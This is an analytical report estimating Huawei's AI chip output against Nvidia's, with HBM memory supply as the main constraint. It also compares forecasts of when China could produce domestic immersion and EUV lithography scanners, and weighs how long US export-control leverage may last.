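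Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported in September 2025 that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. Huawei also planned up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, enough for 800,000 packages with two dies each. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* adds that these projections included dies already in Huawei's inventory, so they do not measure new production alone.

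| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, Commerce Department | Ascend production capacity | 200,000 or fewer | – |
| Bloomberg, on Huawei's plans | 910Cs only | About 300,000 | 600,000 |
| McGuire, median case | All Huawei AI chips | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | All Huawei AI chips | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | All Ascends in 2025; only those with CXMT's HBM in 2026 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
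| Nvidia | Huawei's AI chip sales | 1 million | – |
| White House officials | 910C production capacity | – | "A few million" |
| Grunewald and Akula | Chips with Chinese HBM | – | 600,000 |
| Epoch AI | All Ascends | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 makes most sense as an estimate of how many China could manufacture itself, because it is too low to be the number Huawei sold. Reuters puts Huawei's AI chip revenue that year at $7.5 billion. If Huawei sold 200,000 chips, the average price was $37,500, which is close to the price of about $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. If it sold 805,000, the average was a more plausible $9,300.

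McGuire calls 800,000 chips in 2025 double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published almost the same number as their main forecast three months earlier. He also says they forecast 200,000–300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that range is close to their forecast for 2026, which assumes Huawei has run out of foreign HBM.

Epoch AI's total for 2026 is about five times the one from Patel and colleagues, although the two nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can supply. Epoch AI also counts 750,000 chips with slower memory, a type that Patel and colleagues considered unsuitable for leading models, 430,000 chips from a stockpile that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up in 2025, and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. For chips with Chinese HBM, Patel and colleagues assume eight stacks per chip and Epoch AI assumes four, so Epoch AI's 240,000 chips require much less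 memory and provide only about half as much computing power.

Grunewald and Akula expect far more Chinese HBM, about 7 million "dies" in 2026. They must mean stacks of dies, because 7 million stacks, at eight per chip and a 70% packaging yield, would be enough for about 600,000 chips, which matches their total. Seven million single memory dies would be enough for only about 77,000.

Their figure is also close to what CXMT would make if it ran at its expected year-end rate of 30,000 wafers a month throughout 2026. At 20 good stacks per wafer, that would be 7.2 million stacks. But CXMT is not expected to reach that rate until December, so Epoch AI's lower figure is more convincing for 2026.

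### The gap to Nvidia through 2030

Once the stockpile of foreign memory runs out, Huawei will depend on Chinese memory and smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would support about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That is only slightly more than Huawei's total from all sources in 2026.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power shrinks from about 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028, counting only Ascend chips with Chinese-made HBM. CXMT's expansion closes much of the memory gap, but Nvidia's better chips offset most of the gain. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

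The 1% estimate leaves out chips with slower memory, and Huawei may make more of those than Epoch AI expected. In September 2026 Huawei announced two versions of its next chip, the 960DT for early 2027 and the 960PR for the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the 960PR also lacks HBM and is twice as fast as the 950PR, making 750,000 a year would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents annually, but Huawei's total in 2028 would still be under 2% of Nvidia's.

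Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the training version of the Ascend 960 will arrive three quarters earlier than planned. Because an earlier launch does not give Huawei more HBM, it adds computing power only if the new chip does more arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM than the chip it replaces.

Other researchers reach similar conclusions about the gap. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027 and still has only 2% of Nvidia's computing power. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000–160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from the United States, including chips designed by companies other than Nvidia. Epoch AI's count for Huawei is higher, because the 1.07 million Ascend 950s it includes would alone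 equal about 160,000 B300s in 4-bit arithmetic.

#### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also considers a scenario in which China expands memory production much faster than most analysts expect. It assumes that by the end of 2030 Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, compared with a published estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. They would then be starting 18 times as many HBM wafers a month as at the end of 2026. Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under these assumptions. This equals 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, and Nvidia's output will probably have grown by 2030.

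The estimate depends heavily on the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications. Epoch AI assumes that each chip needs 384 GB of memory. If it needed only 288 GB at the same speed, the same memory supply would support 16–24 million H100-equivalents. With 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month instead of 2 million, the original range would fall to about 8–13 million.

Logic production could also become the limit. One SMIC wafer of Ascend 950 dies currently provides about 13 H100-equivalents. If the next process raised that figure by 20% and packaging yield stayed at 80%, Huawei would need about 83,000–124,000 wafers a month to reach 12–18 million H100-equivalents. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have only 80,000 a month for all its customers in 2027. If SMIC halved its defect density, Huawei would need about 49,000–74,000. China would therefore have to improve both memory and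 logic production to reach the optimistic case, unless Huawei's own fabs supplied much of the logic.

### Other Chinese designers

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing power at 80%. If that holds in 2026, all Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, still less than 5% of Nvidia's output.

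While memory is scarce, the growth of Huawei's rivals affects which companies make China's AI chips more than it affects the total. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as these rivals expand. They also compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. The House Select Committee on China cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei's orders priority.

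Chinese suppliers compare much better with Nvidia on market share within China. They had 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia had 55%, according to Tom's Hardware. But export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of that market, so these shares do not measure how much computing power Chinese companies can produce compared with Nvidia.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

A chip's score in H100-equivalents depends on the number format used for the comparison. Epoch AI normally compares speeds in an 8-bit format. The 910C does not support that format, so Epoch AI compares the two chips' 16-bit speeds instead and counts a 910C as 0.79 of an H100. For a model that the H100 can run in 8 bits but the 910C must run in 16, the 910C would count as only 0.39. Huawei's total for 2026 would then fall from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 710,000.

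Chips also rarely reach their peak speed. According to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, although its rated peak speed is 79% of the H100's.

Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth, with chips using Chinese HBM equal to a projected 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 have the same bandwidth per dollar, although the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. A Chinese company that mainly wants to run existing models may therefore lose less by buying Huawei's chips than the H100-equivalent figures suggest.

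Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. CANN, Huawei's programming software, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, so the real performance gap is probably wider than the gap in peak speeds. The gap could narrow, because Chinese AI companies short of Nvidia chips have reason to improve CANN. Huawei has open-sourced much of CANN, and its 950 chip supports a style of programming that CUDA also uses. Chinese companies still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

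Large systems can partly make up for weaker individual chips, but they need many more chips to do so. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip system but uses more than five times as many chips. All 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would fill only about 130 of the 8,192-chip SuperPoDs that Huawei plans to ship at the end of 2026.

Huawei has also reduced the size of its next system, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, which will connect 4,096 chips instead of the 15,488 announced earlier, 三立新聞網 reports. Experts attribute the cut to shortages of production capacity and HBM, though problems with networking 15,488 chips could also explain it.

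## How long the leverage may last

Scarce memory will probably keep Huawei far behind Nvidia until 2030. After that, American leverage depends on how soon China can replace the foreign scanners, memory and materials it still needs. Forecasts of when Chinese lithography will succeed range from 2027 to 2044, largely because forecasters define success differently.

### When leverage ends

Export leverage is the ability of the United States to change how much AI computing power China has by granting or refusing chips and equipment. A simple formula expresses it as a share:

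leverage = 1 − (China's computing power if the US refuses / its computing power if the US agrees)

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make at most 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM, but more than 5 million if it had enough memory for all of China's advanced logic dies. Those figures put leverage for HBM at about 94%. The 5 million is a ceiling, since making that many chips would take roughly all of SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month. With a quarter of those wafers and enough memory, Huawei could finish about 1 million chips, and leverage would be about 70%.

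Forecasters rarely predict when this share will approach zero. They usually predict one of these events instead:

- A first domestic machine enters production. A Chinese fab sells chips that it printed with a Chinese scanner. One such machine hardly changes how many chips China can make.
- Domestic chips meet Chinese demand. Chinese companies can get as many AI chips as they want without American permission, so a refusal no longer makes much difference. Leverage ends here.
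- China matches American output. This may happen long after leverage has ended, or never, because China could meet its own needs and still make fewer chips than the United States.

In *China's Lithography Leap* (RAND Forecasting Initiative), Ying Yi Dang of the think tank RAND defines full "indigenization" as meeting 100% of China's advanced AI needs with chips made on Chinese equipment. The forecasting questions Dang helped write cover only whether a Chinese company will produce a fast enough lithography scanner.

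Chinese demand for chips will also grow if AI becomes more valuable, and a supply that would have been ample in 2026 could be far too small in 2032. The United States could then keep some leverage even if China no longer needed foreign equipment, because Chinese companies would still want Nvidia's chips in addition to Chinese-made ones.

### From one machine to a fleet

China cannot make AI chips without foreign suppliers until the slowest of its domestic replacements is ready. Suppose scanners, HBM, photoresist and inspection machines each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2035. If these chances were independent, the chance of all four being ready would be about 6% (0.5^4). But success in one area makes success in the others more likely, so the combined chance would be between 6% and 50%. A forecast for scanners alone will therefore tend to give too early a date for China making AI chips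 without foreign suppliers.

The maker of the first good scanner then has to build many more. Aishengna plans about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. If it increased output by 30% a year after that, by 2033 it would have built more than the 343 immersion scanners China has now. If it doubled output every year, it would reach that total in early 2031. SMIC needs only about 17 scanners for its advanced chips, so far fewer would be enough for AI chips if they could handle 7 nm production.

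Building a fleet of EUV machines would take longer. SMIC would need about 25 machines with 100 W light sources to print the finest layers of 60,000 wafers a month. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, six years after its customers began using EUV in volume production.

Matching American output is a much larger task. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. A wafer of Ascend 950 dies supplies about 13 H100-equivalents, or ten after packaging losses, so China would need about 800,000 logic wafers a month to match Nvidia, 13 times SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. If all the chips used HBM, China would also need about 6 million memory wafers a month at CXMT's present yield, or 2.2 million at SK Hynix's. Even the lower figure exceeds all the DRAM wafers in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030.

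### A forecast based on ASML's history

AI Futures Project published the most detailed public forecast in June 2026, together with a publication called The Substrate. It estimates when large-scale commercial use will begin for Chinese immersion scanners that can make 7 nm chips and for Chinese EUV scanners that can make chips at 5 nm and finer.

There are two ways to estimate when China might bring a chip-making technology into commercial production. The industry-level method measures how long the global industry took to go from early work on the technology to commercial production, and adds that time to the year China began. The product-level method matches China's best current machine with an old ASML model, and adds the time ASML and its customers needed to get from that model to commercial production.

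| Machine and method | Interval outside China | Years | Starting point in China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, industry | Nikon's first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion, industry | ASML's first 248 nm scanner (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first 248 nm scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion, product | ASML's 2007 machines to its NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
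| Immersion, product | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | EUV LLC consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | "Made in China 2025" industrial plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | EUV LLC consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Start of serious commercial work, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
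| EUV, product | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

AI Futures Project uses the middle of each range as its median. For immersion scanners, both methods give about 2035. For EUV, the industry-level method gives 2041 and the product-level method 2038. AI Futures Project calls these dates base rates, meaning starting points that forecasters should adjust for other evidence. It argues that anyone who expects either milestone in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

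#### Weaknesses of the method

The forecast depends heavily on ASML, the only company that has succeeded at EUV. Canon and Nikon tried and gave up, so ASML's dates show how long success took but can't be used to estimate how likely China is to fail.

Two other choices of starting dates would widen the published range by only a year at each end. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, 14 years before TSMC's 7 nm production, and adding 14 years to Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype gives 2039. ASML's first dry 193 nm scanner came in 1998, 20 years before TSMC's 7 nm production, and adding 20 years to SMEE's 2011 dry prototype gives 2031.

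A more serious problem is that ASML's dates partly reflect when its customers wanted each node. ASML improved its scanners as customers moved from node to node. No chipmaker was ready to make 7 nm chips in 2007, so ASML had little reason to finish the NXT:1980Di years early. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips and could use a good enough Chinese scanner much sooner. The projected dates for Chinese immersion scanners could therefore be several years too late.

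This objection is weaker for EUV, which chipmakers wanted long before it worked. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes decades of public and private research, followed by large, long-term private investment.

The dates in the range for immersion scanners also refer to two different milestones. The 2033 date is for a machine capable of 7 nm production, while the other three are for commercial production.

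#### The July 2026 reports

A month after the forecast, news broke that China had started manufacturing immersion scanners. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecast.

The news does not contradict the forecast, because the forecast is about 7 nm production and the new scanners are 28 nm-class machines still in trials. AI Futures Project had already accounted for Yuliangsheng's plan for mass production in 2027 and expected a machine similar to ASML's NXT:1950i, which shipped in 2009. The NXT:1980Di came six years after that model, and TSMC's 7 nm production came nine years after it. Adding those intervals to 2027 gives 2033 and 2036, the dates in the forecast.

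The reports make it less likely that the project will stall before production. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move towards "limited commercial deployment". A Tom's Hardware headline, by contrast, understated the expected progress. It said China would complete its first viable 7 nm-capable scanner by 2038, but 2038 is the latest date in the forecast range and refers to large-scale use. If SMIC used Chinese scanners for the fine layers of 7 nm chips before 2030, that would be good evidence that the forecast dates are too late.

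### What other forecasters expect

RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, compares forecasting methods, but its crowd forecasts date from late 2024. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd put the chance of a production-grade Chinese EUV machine before 2030 at 45%. In the Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd put the chance of a Chinese immersion machine before 2026 at 37%. No public evidence shows that China produced the immersion machine in time.

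RAND also consulted a panel of experts, who were slightly more accurate than the crowd, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026). Only the immersion deadline had passed by then, so this result shows little about how well either group can forecast EUV.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus are much more optimistic about China. They give an 87% chance of a yes before 2033 to the question *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*, though its title does not require the machine to be Chinese. In 2025, forecasters gave an 80% chance of a yes before 2028 to *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (2023).

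The earliest EUV date comes from Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023). In 2025 the central estimate was November 2027, and by mid-2026 it had moved to May 2027. AI Futures Project points out that the question requires only a "fully functional" machine, so a single prototype might count. This could explain the May 2027 date, but the 87% forecast for volume production is harder to reconcile with a forecast of 2037 or later.

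Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, according to AI Futures Project. ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial for 13 years, so the date of commercial production remains very uncertain. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, according to Shilov's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. On that estimate, China would reach the industry's 2024 level between 2034 and 2039, and ASML would have advanced further by then.

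In September 2026 analysts at the bank UBS estimated that China would reach high-volume production of immersion scanners in two to five years but was unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce. The analysts studied patents for light sources and lasers and judged China to be where ASML was 15 years before EUV mass production, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Taken literally, that would put China's EUV mass production in 2041. Patents are a better guide to research than to production, and these do not cover mirrors, which may be China's hardest problem.

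Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul also doubts that China can build a high-volume EUV machine within a decade, although he told The Star that a one-off demonstration was possible (*China's EUV goals not likely this decade*).

| Forecast | What counts as success | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale use for 7 nm chips (immersion) or 5 nm chips (EUV) | 2032–2038 | 2037–2044 |
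| RAND crowd, 2024 | A production machine exposing 140 wafers an hour (immersion) or 90 (EUV) | 37% before 2026 | 45% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, 2025 and 2026 | Use in volume production | 80% before 2028 | 87% before 2033 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | A fully functional EUV machine | – | May 2027 |
| Patel, March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV; pre-commercial EUV | By 2030 | By 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production | 2028–2031 | Not before 2036 |
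| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Domestic machines for denser chips than SMIC's | – | After 2030 |

The UBS and AI Futures Project estimates may be closer than they appear. The reports of UBS's estimate do not specify a node. If it refers to 28 nm-class machines, adding the six years ASML took to go from the NXT:1950i to the NXT:1980Di gives 2034–2037 for a 7 nm-capable machine. TNW concludes that the Dutch government's control over immersion scanners will lose its effect in two to five years. If UBS's estimate is for 28 nm-class machines, that may be true for older chips, but control over AI chips would last longer.

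Chinese targets point to similar dates. In early 2026 senior figures in the chip industry proposed a trial run of a fully domestic 7 nm production line during the five-year plan that ends in 2030. Large-scale production would come some years after a successful trial. Earlier targets were too optimistic. The Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic production of immersion scanners before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, but the first domestic scanners were still in trials in 2026.

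### What could bring the dates forward

Chinese engineers already learn from published research, former ASML employees and dismantled machines. Espionage could provide some of the knowledge they still lack. AI Futures Project notes that Chinese hackers have broken into ASML and related institutions several times, and that a former employee took trade secrets to China. Stolen drawings would help engineers design a part but be less useful for learning to make it reliably.

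Money constrains China less than it constrained ASML. The third phase of China's Big Fund, the main state fund for the chip industry, plans to invest $48 billion, with lithography as an explicit target. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on fab equipment to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, according to TrendForce. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese fabs might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, whereas ASML's early customers bought only tens. Suppliers can invest with more confidence if they expect orders on that scale.

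AI could speed up the research by writing control software, simulating designs and getting more information from each experiment. But engineers still have to polish mirrors, process test wafers and run machines for months to see what fails. If AI made half of the work between Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype and commercial production five times faster, that interval would shrink from 11 years to 6.6, and commercial production would start in about 2031 instead of 2036. Even if AI did that half instantly, the remaining physical work would take until 2030. ASML can use AI too, and export controls leave Chinese engineers with less computing power to run it.

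### What could delay them

China's parts suppliers are less experienced than ASML's. SMEE says Chinese firms supply more than 90% of the key components in its machines for printing chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A lens or laser among the remaining components could still delay the whole machine.

Chinese fabs are also less experienced partners than TSMC was for ASML. Government pressure can make them install Chinese scanners, but they have little reason to use them for important layers while ASML's machines still work. A ban on servicing ASML's machines would reduce China's output at first, but it would also push fabs to rely on Chinese scanners sooner.

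If China begins large-scale 5 nm production with EUV in 2038, it will be 18 years after TSMC did so in 2020. Nvidia's chips will have improved over that time, so access to them could still add a great deal to China's computing power.

Outsiders may also find it harder to follow China's progress, so forecasters could be slow to notice a breakthrough or a failure. American Affairs reports that China's commerce ministry put the teardown firm TechInsights on its list of unreliable entities after the firm reported that Huawei had obtained dies from TSMC.

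Immersion scanners seem more likely than EUV machines to arrive before the ASML-based dates, because they are already in fab trials and SMIC has a working 7 nm process to use them in.

### Whether controls speed up China's replacements

ASML and Nvidia argue that if they cannot sell to China, Chinese companies will develop their own products faster. SMEE had trouble finding fabs to test its scanners while they could still buy ASML's, which gives this argument some support. The memory maker YMTC is a clearer example. Before the 2022 restrictions, about half of its equipment came from American suppliers, according to TrendForce. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also concludes that the controls have strengthened China's efforts.

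ASML has a further worry. Shilov points out that Chinese scanner makers could eventually sell their machines abroad and compete with it there.

For chips, the same effect could work through software, since Chinese AI companies that have to use Huawei's chips help improve its programming tools. If Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's software, the United States could also cut them off later. But Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so Nvidia's sales would take few customers from it at present.

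Supporters of controls reply that China had decided to replace foreign suppliers long before the main restrictions. Its government set targets for immersion and EUV scanners in 2015, four years before the Dutch government blocked the first EUV sale. CSIS estimates public funding for China's chip industry since 2014 at $150 billion. Foreign machines also help China become independent, because fabs train engineers on them and Chinese toolmakers take them apart to copy them. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that foreign toolmakers have continued to supply China with large quantities of highly capable equipment.

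China wanted its own equipment anyway, but the controls gave its toolmakers customers who had previously refused to risk buying from them. Nobody can measure how many years this has saved China. Suppose controls reduce China's AI computing power by 70% from 2027 but bring self-sufficiency forward from 2040 to 2035. China would have much less computing power for eight years, but the United States would lose its leverage five years earlier. Whether that would benefit the United States overall depends on which years matter most for AI.

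Ahn told Jo that China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade the United States that restrictions are pointless. ASML and Nvidia can cite the same announcements to argue for more sales, and supporters of the MATCH Act can cite them to argue for tighter controls.

### Selling chips, smuggling and renting computing power

The United States can increase China's computing power much faster by selling it chips than machines. Huawei is expected to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, an amount Nvidia can produce in two weeks. The H200, which the White House has approved for sale to China, does as much arithmetic as an H100, so selling China 880,000 of them would match Huawei's expected output for the year.

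What the United States allows also affects whether it can change its mind later:

| What China gets | When its computing power rises | Can the United States reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented access to chips abroad | Almost at once | Yes, by ending access |
| AI chips | Within months | No, but the chips become outdated |
| HBM | Within months, after packaging | No |
| Scanners | After 11 months to more than three years | Partly, by stopping service and parts |

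Selling China chips gives it more computing power now, while selling it scanners helps it make chips for decades. A government that wants to keep its leverage as long as possible might therefore sell some chips but no scanners, but one that expects the next few years to be decisive would refuse to sell either.

A ban on chip sales is less effective because Chinese companies can rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The US rule of November 2026 restricts this, which increases American leverage if officials can enforce it. Enforcement would require data centres to know who their real customers are, including those that rent through intermediaries.

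Smuggling reduces leverage because China gets some of what the United States refuses to sell. Patel and colleagues believe that one large HBM smuggling scheme stopped after they exposed it, but they expect buyers to find other routes. They also think Huawei uses shell companies to get TSMC to make its network switches and data-centre processors, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. Smuggling HBM on a very large scale would weaken American leverage considerably, though it would not bring China close to Nvidia.

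### Why the pace of AI progress matters

A given delay matters more when AI advances quickly. If the computing power behind leading AI models grows fourfold each year, a country that is two years behind has a sixteenth of the leaders' computing power. If it grows 50% each year, the same country has almost half as much as the leaders.

How much the leverage matters also depends on when AI transforms the economy. If that happens in 2029, China will have to compete with the chips it can make, buy or smuggle by then, and its scanners would make little difference even under the more optimistic forecasts. If it happens in 2040, China could have had a large fleet of 7 nm-capable scanners for several years and perhaps its first EUV machines in production.

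Patel made a similar argument in a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said OpenAI had ended 2025 with about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and expected it and Anthropic to each have 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, while Chinese AI companies were growing much more slowly. If the investment pays off, American companies can use the income to build more data centres and extend their lead. He also expected Chinese companies to learn less from American models as those models increasingly deliver finished work without showing their reasoning.

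Patel thinks that if AI progress is slower and the investments disappoint, China could use the time to build a complete supply chain and eventually produce more than the United States and its allies. He did not give a date because he considers estimates for 2035 too uncertain.
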